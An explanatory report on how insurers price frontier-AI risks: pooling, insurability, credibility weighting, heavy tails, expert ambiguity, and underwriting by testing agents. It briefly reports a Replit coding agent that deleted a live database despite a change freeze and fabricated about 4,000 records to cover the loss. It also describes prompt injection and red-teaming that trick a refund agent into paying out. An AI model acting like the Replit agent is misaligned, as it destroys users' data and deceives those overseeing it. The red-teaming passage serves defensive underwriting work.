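# How insurers price and underwrite novel, correlated harms from frontier AI

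## What insurance needs, and what frontier AI puts at risk

In an insurance contract, the insurer agrees to pay for another party's possible losses in return for a fixed sum. Businesses buy insurance against risks such as fire, theft and lawsuits, and some projects cannot start without it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) recounts that electric utilities refused to build nuclear plants until insurance capped what an accident could cost them. Insurers now face risks from frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and the agents that companies build on them (programs that take an instruction in plain language, make a plan and act on it with little supervision).

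Insurers normally set prices from past claims and rely on losses striking different customers at different times. Frontier AI has produced few claims to learn from, and thousands of an insurer's customers may be using the same model.

### How a policy works

In an example with invented figures, a firm that fits kitchens buys a liability policy, which pays what the firm owes to other people when it harms them. The premium, the price for one year, is $700. The policy has a limit of $1 million, the most it will pay, and a retention of $5,000, the part of a loss that the firm bears before the policy pays anything. A fitter leaves a water pipe loose and floods the flat below, and the neighbour asks for $55,000. The firm makes a claim, which is a request for its insurer to pay. The insurer checks that the policy covers this sort of accident and pays $50,000, and the firm pays the other $5,000.

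If the water had ruined the whole building, at a cost of $1.3 million, the firm would have paid the first $5,000, the insurer the next $1 million, and the firm the remaining $295,000.

A small insurer may still not want to risk a million dollars on one kitchen fitter, so it buys insurance of its own, called reinsurance. Cutler and Zeckhauser's *Reinsurance for Catastrophes and Cataclysms* describes this as a way for insurers to shed risks in which they are too concentrated. Suppose a reinsurer has agreed to pay whatever exceeds $250,000 on any one claim. On a million-dollar claim, the insurer pays $250,000 and the reinsurer pays $750,000. Under other reinsurance contracts, the two companies split every premium and every loss in a fixed proportion.

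### Why pooling works

Nobody can predict whether a particular firm will flood a flat next year, but an insurer that covers enough similar firms hardly needs to know.

Suppose each firm has a 1% chance of making one $50,000 claim in a year, and one firm's accident doesn't change the chance of another's. An insurer with n policies, each with a chance p of a claim, expects np claims. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number of claims typically is from np, is √(np(1−p)). Both grow as the insurer sells more policies, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of n, so it shrinks as a share of expected claims.

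| Policies sold | Expected claims | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of expected claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | about 1 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 10 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | about 100 | 1% |

The insurer with 100 policies pays nothing in about 37% of years and at least double what it expected in about 26%. The insurer with 10,000 policies pays between 80 and 120 claims, or $4 million to $6 million, in roughly nineteen years out of twenty. A textbook chapter, *The Insurance Solution and Institutions*, identifies the insurer's own risk with this standard deviation. The insurer has already charged for the accidents it expects, so the threat to it is a year when claims depart from the forecast.

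This is the law of large numbers, which *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) states on the condition that risks are "mutually independent and identically distributed". (The paper says that the variance of losses in the pool falls as the pool grows, but strictly, the variance of the average loss per policy falls.) If one event could trigger all 10,000 policies together, the long-run average might still be $5 million a year, but it could arrive as a single bill for $500 million.

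### What makes a risk insurable

Baruch Berliner published the usual checklist for judging whether a risk is insurable in 1982. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a risk is more insurable the more of the criteria it meets. The fullest application to AI is *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body. It assesses generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code on request, against nine criteria.

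| Criterion | What an insurable risk needs | Where generative AI strains it |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses come by chance, independently, at a rate the insurer can estimate | Without systematic testing, the failure rate is hard to judge |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer could survive the worst single event | Faulty code, or a failure in health care or finance, could spread across industries |
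| Average loss | Moderate losses per event | Fines and large-scale misinformation could make the typical loss high |
| Loss frequency | Enough similar events to learn from | There is little history, and uses differ too much to form one pool |
| Information | The buyer knows little that the insurer does not | Insurers struggle to verify a buyer's safeguards |
| Premium | Covers losses and costs, and buyers can afford it | Uncertainty raises the price, above all for small firms |
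| Limits | High enough to be useful to buyers | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover fits society's values | Some outputs are harmful or biased |
| Law | Cover is legal, and the liabilities are clear | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

Jia and colleagues rate three criteria as the most strained: maximum loss, average loss and information. They say their ratings are subjective, and they rated ordinary business use of generative AI in early 2025, so the table is only a rough guide to frontier systems. They are less worried about loss frequency, since they expect enough incidents to work with in the medium term. On the table's first row, the difficulty is that nobody knows how often an AI model will err. The randomness of its errors does not in itself make it a bad risk, because insurers want losses whose timing nobody can plan.

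The information problem has two parts. Firms that know they are risky may be the most eager to buy insurance (adverse selection), and firms that have bought it may stop taking care (moral hazard). In the survey behind the report, which covered 600 people who influence insurance buying in six countries, interest in AI cover was higher among heavy users of AI and among firms that had already suffered a severe AI failure. This is only weak evidence of adverse selection, because a firm that has suffered a failure may now take precautions.

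Trout and colleagues think the largest losses are getting larger. They compare an airline chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 with the wrongful-death suits of 2025, and argue that capability is improving faster than reliability. A handful of lawsuits cannot establish the shape of a loss distribution, but larger losses would add to an insurer's concerns about the second and third rows of the table.

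Independence has no row of its own here and is included under "randomness", which is odd because pooling depends on independence. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the checklist to six criteria and lists independence separately. It compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concludes that the only new difficulty is the dependence of many businesses on a few models. It regards other difficulties, such as intentional wrongdoing, as new forms of old insurance problems.

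### Developers, deployers and whose loss it is

Developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train and supply frontier models. Deployers use a developer's model in their own products or operations. Examples include an airline with a chatbot and a software company whose whole product is built on another company's model.

Either kind of company can suffer a loss itself (a first-party loss) or owe money to somebody it has harmed (third-party liability). In the standard example of a deployer's liability, Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had made up when answering a customer. For a deployer's own loss, Trout and colleagues cite a coding agent from the software company Replit. Despite instructions to freeze all changes, the agent deleted a live database and then fabricated about 4,000 records to cover the gap. The business that relied on the database suffered that loss directly,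 without any lawsuit.

Developers can face lawsuits over harm to users. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who killed himself in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT about his mental health, sued OpenAI. They allege that the company designed the product to foster psychological dependency (EconoFact, *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?*, 2026). A developer could also suffer a first-party loss if one of its own AI agents corrupted the company's code while working on it.

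Contracts can move a loss from one company to another. Jia and colleagues note that suppliers of generative models usually add liability waivers, which leave the customer-facing business responsible for the harm. So a defect in a developer's model may reach insurers as a claim on a deployer's policy.

Developers and deployers also fail the pooling test in different ways. There are very few developers, and any one of them can owe a great deal. In 2025, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit over its training data. Insurers don't have 10,000 similar customers over which to average such losses, and some developers look instead to their own funds or to a captive, an insurance company owned by its policyholders. Deployers are numerous enough to pool, but Trout and colleagues cite a figure showing that three suppliers account for over 80% of deployments, so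 a failure at one supplier may cause losses for many deployers at once.

### Which policy pays

Hardly any businesses have insurance specifically for AI, so when AI causes a loss, they look first to the policies they already have. Four kinds matter most.

- General liability covers injury to other people and damage to their property from the ordinary running of a business. The kitchen fitter's policy is of this kind.
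- Professional liability, also known as errors and omissions or E&O, covers clients' claims over mistakes in a service.
- Cyber insurance covers hacking, data breaches and similar attacks, including both the firm's own costs and other people's claims.
- Directors' and officers' liability, or D&O, covers a company's leaders personally when somebody sues them over their decisions.

Which policy applies can depend on how a lawyer describes the event. In Leung and colleagues' examples, a legal citation that a model made up looks like professional negligence, while a forged video of a chief executive might fall under crime or cyber insurance.

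Any kind of policy can treat AI in one of three ways. Suppose the kitchen firm starts using AI design software, the software puts a gas pipe in the wrong place, and a house burns down. If the firm's policy neither names nor excludes AI, it has silent AI cover, and the insurer may well have to pay even though it never considered the software when it set the price. If the policy expressly promises to pay for stated AI losses, such as errors by design software, it has affirmative AI cover. Finally, the policy may contain an exclusion, a clause that removes AI losses from its cover.

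Silent cover appears to be the norm. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026, although the lead author works for a company in the AI insurance business and nobody can measure silent exposure very precisely. Buyers seem to be counting on this cover. In the Geneva Association's survey, more than 60% of medium-sized and large firms believed that their existing insurance already covered generative AI, and according to EconoFact, ordinary cyber and general liability policies do cover many AI risks. A silent policy can therefore protect the buyer well, but the insurer has taken on a risk without charging for it.

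### What goes into a premium

The kitchen fitter's $700 premium has four parts: the pure premium, expenses, capital costs and profit. The pure premium is the largest. It is the expected insured loss for one policy over its term, here 1% of $50,000, or $500. Expenses, say $160, pay for staff, brokers and claims handling. Profit is $25.

The remaining $15 is the capital load, the part of a premium that pays for the capital an insurer holds against unusually bad years. The insurer with 10,000 policies expects 100 claims but wants to be able to pay 130, three standard deviations above the average. The 30 extra claims would cost $1.5 million. If investors want 10% a year for putting that money at risk, they must get $150,000, or $15 a policy.

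The same kitchen fitter would pay more at the insurer with only 100 policies. That insurer expects one claim and, by the same rule, must be able to pay four. It therefore needs $150,000 of capital, which costs $15,000 a year, or $150 a policy. The fitter is no more careless, so the pure premium is still $500, but the capital load is ten times as high.

Buyers will accept only a limited price increase. Over two thirds of the firms in the Geneva Association's survey said they would pay at least 10% more for insurance that covered generative AI. On a $700 premium that is $70, about half of what the tenfold rise in capital load would cost. Some firms might pay more than that, but survey answers may also overstate what firms would actually pay.

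For an AI risk, the insurer has few past claims to estimate the 1% from. The thirty spare claims are enough only if the policyholders' accidents are independent of one another.

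## Estimating expected losses when there are few claims

A pure premium is the expected number of claims (the frequency) multiplied by the average payment per claim (the severity). For the kitchen fitter, the frequency was 0.01 claims a year and the severity was $50,000.

An established insurer estimates both numbers from its own claims, and the estimates improve as it pays more claims. If claims are independent and arrive at a steady rate, the typical percentage error in the estimated frequency shrinks with the square root of the number of claims, as in pooling. The error is about 10% with 100 claims and 50% with four. Under one traditional rule, actuaries, who calculate insurance prices, base a price wholly on an insurer's own experience only if it has at least 1,082 claims. With that many claims, the estimated frequency falls within 5% of the true value nine times out of ten.

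Claims over AI errors are still sparse, and some of those on record are a poor guide to future ones. Andrews reports in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* that the cyber insurer Coalition analysed nearly 200 claims from 2023–25 and found chatbots cited in 5% of the web privacy claims. The plaintiffs alleged under a Florida law from 1969 that chatbot suppliers had intercepted customers' conversations without consent, which did not require the chatbot to have made a mistake. Such cases tell an insurer almost nothing about how to price the risk that an AI invents a refund policy or deletes a database. Public databases of AI incidents don't help much either, because they rarely if ever give the cost in dollars, as Trout and colleagues note.

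### Borrowing a rate

The easiest substitute for claims data is the price of an established kind of insurance. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, the consultant Joerg Proeve writes that technology companies can buy ordinary professional liability insurance with an AI clause added. The insurer sets the premium from the company's revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, as it would for a payroll tool, and does not examine the AI.

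An insurer's starting price depends heavily on which existing kind of insurance it borrows from. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a year's cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit, while professional liability insurance for technology companies costs 0.3% to 3%. An insurer may therefore start from a price six times as high if it treats an AI agent's misbehavior as a professional mistake rather than a cyber incident. These premiums cover expenses and profit as well as expected losses.

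Insurers can use losses from familiar risks to estimate the severity of AI claims more easily than their frequency. Trout and colleagues argue that if a chatbot reproduces copyrighted text, gives bad financial advice or causes a data breach, the legal cost should be much the same as if an employee had done it. Past losses are a weaker guide to how often a chatbot will do these things. Ordinary software normally does the same thing every time and has a narrow job, whereas an agent takes open-ended instructions. Employees make mistakes too, but a whole workforce doesn't change overnight, as a model in effect does when its developer updates it.

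The insurer also has to decide what to multiply the borrowed rate by. Suppose two companies each have $50 million in revenue. Each year, one uses AI to summarise 10,000 internal documents, and the other uses AI agents to handle 2 million customer requests. At a rate of 40 cents per $1,000 of revenue, each pays $20,000. If the insurer collected the same $40,000 in proportion to the number of tasks, the first company would pay about $200 and the second about $39,800. Trout and colleagues prefer usage for this reason, and suggest measuring it by the number of requests sent to the model or the amount of text processed. Their proposed formula multiplies severity, probability and usage, adjusts the result for the system's design, the industry and the risk of simultaneous losses, and then adds a profit margin.

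Usage is still an imperfect measure of risk, because a thousand document summaries may be less dangerous than one bank transfer. The formula also lacks values for its adjustments.

### How cyber insurers set their early prices

Cyber insurers faced a similar shortage of claims. US insurers file their policies and pricing rules with state regulators. In the published version of *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues used filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California to examine what the policies covered, what insurers asked applicants about security, and how they calculated premiums. Weber (2018), in *RAND draft report on cyber insurance sees more exclusions from IoT*, reports that a draft version included nearly 200 policies.

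Schneier (2017), in *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies*, quotes the abstract of a study that found "a surprising variation in the sophistication of the equations" used to price cyber insurance. Many policies had a flat rate based on expected loss. Others adjusted the price for the customer's revenue or assets, its industry, the limit and the retention. Only the more sophisticated policies accounted for the customer's security measures, which the insurer learned about through a questionnaire.

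Such crude pricing did not ruin the insurers. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout, lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, examines their loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums). Insurers usually aim for 40% to 60%. The cyber insurance industry's ratio was only 32.4% in 2017, even though the NotPetya attack that year caused about $3 billion in insured losses. Ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 during a surge in ransomware (attacks that lock a victim's files until the victim pays), and insurers raised their prices. Trout attributes the surge to the shift to remote work during the pandemic and notes that ratios later fell back to their earlier level.

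This is only partly encouraging for AI insurers. Trout concedes that cyber insurers also protected themselves with exclusions and low limits for catastrophes, so their results weren't due to good pricing alone. An industry-wide ratio also doesn't show whether some customers were overcharged and others undercharged, because the two can offset each other. An AI insurer with a flat rate could make money overall while its careful customers subsidized its careless ones, but this might last only until the careful customers left.

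### Giving a short record its proper weight

Once an insurer has sold policies for a while, it has a little experience of its own to set beside the borrowed rate. Credibility is the weight, from 0 to 1, that it gives to a policyholder's own claims, or to those of a small group of policyholders, rather than to outside information. If Z is the credibility, then

estimated frequency = Z × own frequency + (1 − Z) × outside frequency, where Z = n/(n + k).

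Here n is the number of years of experience, and k is the number of years at which Z is one half, so that the insurer gives its own experience and the outside rate equal weight.

In theory, k is the average random variance in one policyholder's claims from year to year, divided by the variance in underlying risk between policyholders. It is large when luck explains most of the difference between good and bad years, in which case the insurer should adjust its estimate slowly, and small when some policyholders are much riskier than others, because even a short record then helps to tell them apart. A car insurer can estimate both variances from its claims, but an AI insurer that uses the formula has to guess k as well as the frequency of claims.

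Suppose an insurer covers frontier developers for liability, with a limit of $100 million each. It starts with a frequency of 0.02 claims per developer per year, based on borrowed rates and its own judgement, and sets k at 50. It has covered five developers for three years, or 15 developer-years, without a claim. Then Z = 15/65 = 0.23, and the estimated frequency is 0.23 × 0 + 0.77 × 0.02 = 0.0154. If the average payment is $60 million, the pure premium is about $0.92 million per developer per year.

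Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, equate this procedure with Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. The two agree exactly in the following case. Let the true frequency be λ. If claims arrive independently at that rate (a Poisson process), the probability of x claims in n years is proportional to λˣe⁻ⁿᵞ, writing γ for λ in the exponent. The insurer doesn't know λ, so it describes its initial belief with a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive numbers. The curve's height at λ is proportional to λᵃ⁻¹e⁻ᵇᵞ, and its mean is a/b. Bayes's theorem tells the insurer to multiply the two expressions. The product is another gamma curve, with a + x in place of a and b + n in place of b, so the new mean is

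(a + x)/(b + n) = [n/(n + b)] × (x/n) + [b/(n + b)] × (a/b).

This is the credibility formula with *k* = *b*. The initial belief works like an imaginary record of *a* claims in *b* years. In the example, that record is one claim in 50 developer-years, and adding 15 real developer-years without a claim gives an estimate of 1/65, or 0.0154 claims per developer-year.

A second underwriter (a person who decides which risks to accept and at what price) might start with a frequency of 0.10, also with k = 50, which is like adding 50 imaginary years with five claims. After the same 15 years without a claim, the estimate is 5/65, or 0.077, and the pure premium is about $4.6 million. The underwriters disagreed by a factor of five before they saw any evidence, and they still do, because a record with no claims reduces both estimates by the same proportion.

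A different k doesn't settle the argument, as long as both underwriters use it:

| k | Z after 15 years | Pure premium, starting from 0.02 | Pure premium, starting from 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | $0.30 million | $1.50 million |
| 50 | 0.23 | $0.92 million | $4.62 million |
| 500 | 0.03 | $1.17 million | $5.83 million |

The first row is a problem for an insurer that wants to be modest about what it knows. Hogarth and Kunreuther note that actuaries use a more spread-out initial belief when past experience is limited, which in this formula means a smaller k. A smaller k gives more weight to the quiet years, so an underwriter who admits to knowing very little sets the lowest price.

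The 15 years without a claim help somewhat in choosing between the two underwriters. With k at 50, the chance of such a record was 77% under the first underwriter's belief and 27% under the second's. An insurer that began by giving them equal weight should now give the first about 74%, and its blended pure premium falls from $3.6 million to about $1.9 million. One claim would reverse most of this change. It would double the first underwriter's figure to $1.85 million and raise the second's to $5.5 million.

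### Severity and the policy limit

Insurers also have to estimate the $60 million average payment in this example. They usually fit a curve to past losses and use it to estimate the chance of larger ones. For liability and catastrophe risks, they often choose a heavy-tailed curve, on which enormous losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Trout and colleagues fear that AI agents could produce losses of this kind, with a few huge events accounting for most of the expected cost.

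A Pareto curve is the standard example. Suppose the smallest claim against a developer costs $25 million, and the chance that a claim exceeds x million dollars is (25/x)ᶜ. A smaller exponent c gives a heavier tail. With a limit of L million dollars and no retention, the average payment per claim, in millions of dollars, is 25 plus the area under this curve between 25 and L.

| Exponent c | Chance that a claim exceeds $1 billion | Average loss with no limit | Average payment, $100 million limit | Average payment, $1 billion limit |
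|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06% | $50 million | $44 million | $49 million |
| 1.5 | 0.4% | $75 million | $50 million | $67 million |
| 1 | 2.5% | infinite | $60 million | $117 million |

In the last row, the average loss is infinite, so the running average never settles on a fixed value as losses accumulate. No insurer could price unlimited cover for such a risk, but the average payment under a $100 million limit is $60 million. If a policy with this limit had covered Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, the insurer would have paid at most $100 million.

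A low limit also makes the choice of curve less important. The heaviest curve in the table gives a price about a third higher than the lightest under a $100 million limit, but more than twice as high under a $1 billion limit. A low limit doesn't reduce the effect of the two underwriters' fivefold disagreement about frequency, because it caps the size of each payment but not the number of payments.

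AI insurers have few large losses to help them choose a loss curve, and the size of the loss in some of the best-known cases is still unsettled. Google's AI search summaries falsely described a Minnesota solar company, Wolf River Electric, as the defendant in a lawsuit, and the company sued Google. Trout and colleagues put the company's lost contracts at tens of millions of dollars. Until the case ends, an insurer can't tell whether to record that amount, a small fraction of it or nothing.

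### Asking experts

When an insurer can't rely on claims or borrowed rates, it can write a scenario and ask experts how likely it is and how much it would cost. For example, a faulty update might cause coding agents to delete customers' databases. The insurer would estimate how many customers use the model, how many keep backups and what it costs to restore a database. An engineer can help with most of these estimates, but the probability of the faulty update is largely a matter of opinion.

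Insurers can combine opinions by taking a weighted average. If one expert puts the chance of a loss at 10%, another puts it at 30% and the insurer trusts them equally, it uses 20%. Hogarth and Kunreuther show that this average is safe for a single policy but understates the risk of several, because every policy is underpriced if the second expert is right. For 100 policies whose losses are otherwise independent, the expected number of claims is 20 either way, but the standard deviation is 4 if everybody agrees on 20% and nearly 11 if the true chance is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. Doubt about the rate therefore makes losses on different policies correlated, and the insurer needs more capital.

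Nuclear power offers the most favourable precedent for expert judgement. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that in 1981 Chernick and colleagues inferred from nuclear insurers' premiums that the insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years. The government's Rasmussen Report had estimated once in 20,000. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed the accident record in 1992, the insurers' figure proved more accurate.

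The insurers may deserve slightly less credit than this suggests. If they added a margin to their premiums for their own uncertainty, the frequency calculated from those premiums would be higher than the one they expected. Even so, their prices were more accurate than the official estimate, although they had very few accidents to base them on.

Scenarios don't help with events that nobody thinks of. Life insurers had planned for pandemics, and Trout finds that they came through COVID-19 fairly well. Business interruption insurers had not imagined long lockdowns and lost heavily. Before the September 11, 2001 attacks, US commercial policies typically covered terrorism at no extra charge.

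### Charging for disputed odds

Economists call a probability ambiguous when data are too thin to estimate it or experts disagree about it. Actuaries commonly deal with ambiguity by multiplying the expected loss by 1 + m, where m is a margin for doubt. According to Hogarth and Kunreuther, the actuarial literature does not discuss how large m should be. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reports three postal surveys of what insurance professionals do in practice.

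The first survey went to 1,165 members of the Casualty Actuarial Society, and 463 sent valid replies. In one scenario, a computer manufacturer wanted to sell a warranty on 100,000 machines, covering a component that costs $100 to repair. Versions of the scenario differed in whether the chance of failure was known or ambiguous, and whether the components failed independently or all together. The table shows the median answers, converted to prices per machine.

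| Chance of failure | Expected cost | Independent, known chance | Independent, ambiguous chance | All together, known chance | All together, ambiguous chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.10 | $0.11 | $0.50 | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| 1% | $1.00 | $1.05 | $2.00 | $1.22 | $11.11 |
| 10% | $10.00 | $10.00 | $12.50 | $12.50 | $25.00 |

Ambiguity raised the price most, in proportion, when failures were rare, and it had a much larger effect when all the machines failed together. Both conditions apply to frontier AI. Only 14 to 22 actuaries answered each version, so the exact multiples are not very reliable, but the pattern is clear. Another six actuaries, all of whom had received an ambiguous version, refused to insure the risk.

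The second survey asked underwriters at 190 insurance companies to price a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, which has an expected cost of $10,000. In 171 questionnaires from 43 companies, the average price to insure against a leaking underground chemical tank was $17,500 when both the chance and the size of the loss were known. It rose to $27,000 when experts disagreed about the chance, and to $32,300 when the size of the loss was uncertain too. In the third survey, reinsurance underwriters also set higher prices when the risk was uncertain, although only 123 of 1,390 replied.

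Some of this extra charge is reasonable. When several insurers estimate the same unknown risk, the one with the lowest estimate offers the lowest price and wins the customer, but that estimate is quite likely to be too low. Economists call this the winner's curse, and a sensible insurer adds a margin to guard against it. Uncertainty about the rate also makes a group of otherwise independent policies riskier, as in the example of the two experts.

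Neither reason fully explains the last column of the table. If all the machines fail together, the insurer has in effect made one large bet. Hogarth and Kunreuther show that in the standard economic theory of risk, only the average probability matters for such a bet, so ambiguity should make no difference. But at a 1% chance of failure, ambiguity raised the median price about ninefold. Some actuaries may have wanted a price they could defend to their colleagues if the loss happened.

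Kunreuther and colleagues also warn that several people may add a margin for the same doubt. If an actuary, an underwriter and a reinsurer each add 25% without telling the others, they together raise the price by 95%. In follow-up interviews, reinsurance underwriters said they would usually charge more if experts disagreed or the risk was unfamiliar, but tended to refuse cover at any price if they suspected there was something important they didn't know. An AI developer knows a great deal about its model that an insurer doesn't, so insurers may refuse to cover the developer.

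The surveys are over thirty years old, and the respondents didn't risk losing customers by quoting high prices. In a real market, competition may push prices down. Trout expects that if governments required AI companies to buy broad liability insurance, some insurers would keep prices low to win customers and collect claims data. For catastrophe cover of up to a few hundred million dollars for a frontier developer, though, his conversations with insurers suggested premiums of 6% to 10% of the limit, or $6 million to $10 million on a $100 million limit. A buyer who sees only a premium in that range can't tell which estimate of expected losses it is based on. It could come from the second underwriter's pure premium of $4.6 million after adding expenses and capital costs, or from the first underwriter's $0.92 million with a very large margin for uncertainty.

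### Why AI claims go out of date

So far, every claim-free year has counted equally, however long ago it was. This is reasonable for a kitchen fitter, because water pipes don't change much from one year to the next. Trout and colleagues argue that AI claims lose their value as evidence within months. They point out that the length of task an agent can complete without human help is doubling roughly every four months, and that new uses and new weaknesses appear about as quickly. In their view, an insurer that starts with low limits, waits for claims and then adjusts its prices will always be basing those prices on outdated technology.

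Liability claims make the delay worse because a lawsuit can take years to settle. At this pace, task lengths would double nine times during a three-year lawsuit, making them about 500 times as long. Losses won't necessarily grow as much, because an agent that can work alone for longer may do more damage but may also make fewer mistakes on the jobs customers already give it.

Trout and colleagues' own figures suggest that old claims can mislead an insurer in either direction. From 2023 to 2025, their index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year, while their measure of usage grew by about 350% a year. Over the two years, incidents increased about fourfold, but incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%. An insurer that charged by usage at the 2023 rate would have been charging about five times too much by 2025, and one that charged a fixed amount for each AI user could easily have undercharged.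 The researchers call the data too noisy for strong conclusions, and the index comes from a company that sells AI insurance.

New uses of existing law can change the claims rate even if the technology stays the same. The chatbot privacy suits in Coalition's data depended on lawyers finding a new use for a 1969 statute, and once a few had done so, others could copy them.

An insurer can respond by changing its prices often. Most commercial policies last only a year, and cyber insurers raised prices after the ransomware surge. An executive at the insurer AXA XL told S&P Global that he would expect insurers to adjust prices for particular industries if attacks on them increased significantly. Fast-moving technology may even help, because it gives insurers more chances to learn. Trout and colleagues estimate that AI agents go through a cycle of development, use and improvement in about eight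 months, compared with about ten years for cars.

Frequent repricing works best for deployers' own losses. An insurer with 10,000 deployers and a 1% annual claims rate expects about 25 claims a quarter, give or take five. If the rate doubles, it will see about 50, far too many to be explained by chance, and it can raise the price of new policies, though not of those it has already sold. It hardly needs last year's claims to do this, but it does need customers to report losses promptly. They can do that for a deleted database, but not for a lawsuit that nobody has filed yet.

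There are too few developers for this to work. Suppose the insurer still covers five a year and counts each year's experience half as much as the next year's. Its 15 developer-years then count as 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 = 8.75, and the credibility drops from 0.23 to 0.15. Waiting won't help much, because the total can never exceed ten developer-years, so the credibility can never exceed 0.17. At least 83% of the weight would always stay on the outside rate, which the two underwriters disagreed about. Changing the price every quarter would only lower it slightly each time until a developer made a claim. Trout and colleagues would instead have insurers test each AI system directly and use the scores in setting the price.

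## Testing the AI system in place of counting claims

A test can give an insurer evidence about the customer's current system within days, before anyone has suffered a loss. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), certifies AI agents and sells insurance for them, so it stands to benefit if insurers adopt the approach that Trout and colleagues recommend.

### From application to quote

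An online furniture shop might want to insure its AI customer-service agent, which handles 500,000 conversations a year and can issue refunds. The shop wants cover for refunds the agent promises by mistake and for money that fraudsters trick the agent into paying.

The underwriter starts with a description of the system. Trout and colleagues suggest asking whether the agent deals with customers, whether it acts or only recommends, how closely people supervise it and how open-ended its job is. They also suggest finding out who in the company is responsible for the agent and whether that person can explain its safeguards.

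One check on the safeguards is the "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three powers: reading material from untrusted people, seeing private data, and contacting outsiders or making important changes. The shop's agent has all three, because it reads strangers' messages, looks up their orders and pays out money. A customer could hide an instruction in a message (a prompt injection) and get the agent to pay a false refund. The shop therefore agrees to have an employee approve any refund above $1,000 and caps the agent's refunds at $50,000 a day.

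Testers then try the agent on 2,000 realistic conversations. It misstates the refund policy in 10 of them, an error rate of 0.5%.

They also attack it on purpose, which the industry calls red teaming. Suppose they find wording that makes the agent refund $900 for a sofa nobody bought. A fraudster could repeat this until the agent reached its daily cap. The shop checks its refunds only every second day, so it could lose $100,000. The shop blocks that wording, but somebody may find another. Trout and colleagues would use attacks like this to estimate how large a loss could be, and ordinary performance tests to estimate how often the agent fails.

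The underwriter can now calculate a pure premium for ordinary mistakes:

error rate × uses × share of errors causing a loss × average loss = 0.005 × 500,000 × 0.02 × $400 = $20,000.

For fraud, the underwriter guesses there is a 5% chance each year of losing the full $100,000, which adds $5,000. If the pure premium makes up the same share of the price as it did for the kitchen fitter, the quote is $35,000.

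The quote requires the shop to maintain its refund limits, keep logs and tell the insurer before it changes the model. Trout and colleagues propose an audit in two rounds, with time between them to fix problems, followed by new tests every quarter and a full audit every year. A customer that leaves problems unfixed would pay more or lose its cover at renewal, and one with better safeguards would get a discount. Trout and colleagues cite discounts of up to 25% in cyber insurance, and differences of up to about 40% in nuclear premiums based on engineers' safety reports.

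Between tests, the model's developer could tell the insurer which version the shop is using, whether its content filters are on and how often the agent takes important actions. It could also report whether conversations have drifted from sofa deliveries to other topics, for example financial advice. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to rely on frequent audits at first and to form these partnerships with developers later.

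### The number that the test does not supply

The error rate in this example came from the test, the number of conversations from the shop's logs and the $400 from its refund records. The underwriter guessed the 2%. Many customers who get a wrong answer never act on it, and others accept a correction. A test ends when the agent has answered, so it can't show what the customer would have done next.

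The table shows the pure premium for ordinary mistakes under different guesses. Its outer columns use the ends of a 95% confidence interval for the error rate, given 10 errors in 2,000 tests.

| Share of errors causing a loss | Error rate 0.24% | Error rate 0.5% | Error rate 0.92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $2,400 | $5,000 | $9,200 |
| 2% | $9,600 | $20,000 | $36,800 |
| 10% | $48,000 | $100,000 | $184,000 |

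With 20,000 tests and 100 errors, the interval would shrink to between 0.41% and 0.61%, and the middle row would range from about $16,000 to $24,000. The differences between the rows would be as large as before. To reduce them, the shop could study complaints from a trial period or look up how often customers held it to mistakes made by human staff. Either way, the insurer would again be relying on past experience, although complaints are much more common than insurance claims.

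In his article for Insurance Thought Leadership, Proeve says an underwriter would need a measurable property of an AI system that predicts how often claims occur, how much they cost and how they add up across many customers. He had not seen anyone publicly demonstrate one.

### What Munich Re, Armilla and AIUC test

The reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018 under the name aiSure. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its staff first review how the customer built the model, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data or poor monitoring. They then use the model's past results to estimate how likely it is to underperform. Munich Re told Computer Weekly that the premium depends on the model's robustness and that the method works for any "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

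Munich Re's slides for the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) treat a model's predictions much as an insurer treats a pool of policies. Some predictions will be wrong, and the insurance covers errors above the expected rate. Suppose the company that supplied the furniture shop's agent guarantees an error rate of no more than 1% and promises to pay the shop $10 for every error beyond that. At the measured rate of 0.5%, the agent would make 2,500 errors a year, give or take about 50, so bad luck alone would almost never take it past the guaranteed limit of 5,000. The insurer is therefore covering the risk that the error rate itself will rise. If it rose to 1.5%, the agent would make 2,500 errors above the limit, and the payment would be $25,000. If there is a 10% chance of that happening, the expected payment is $2,500.

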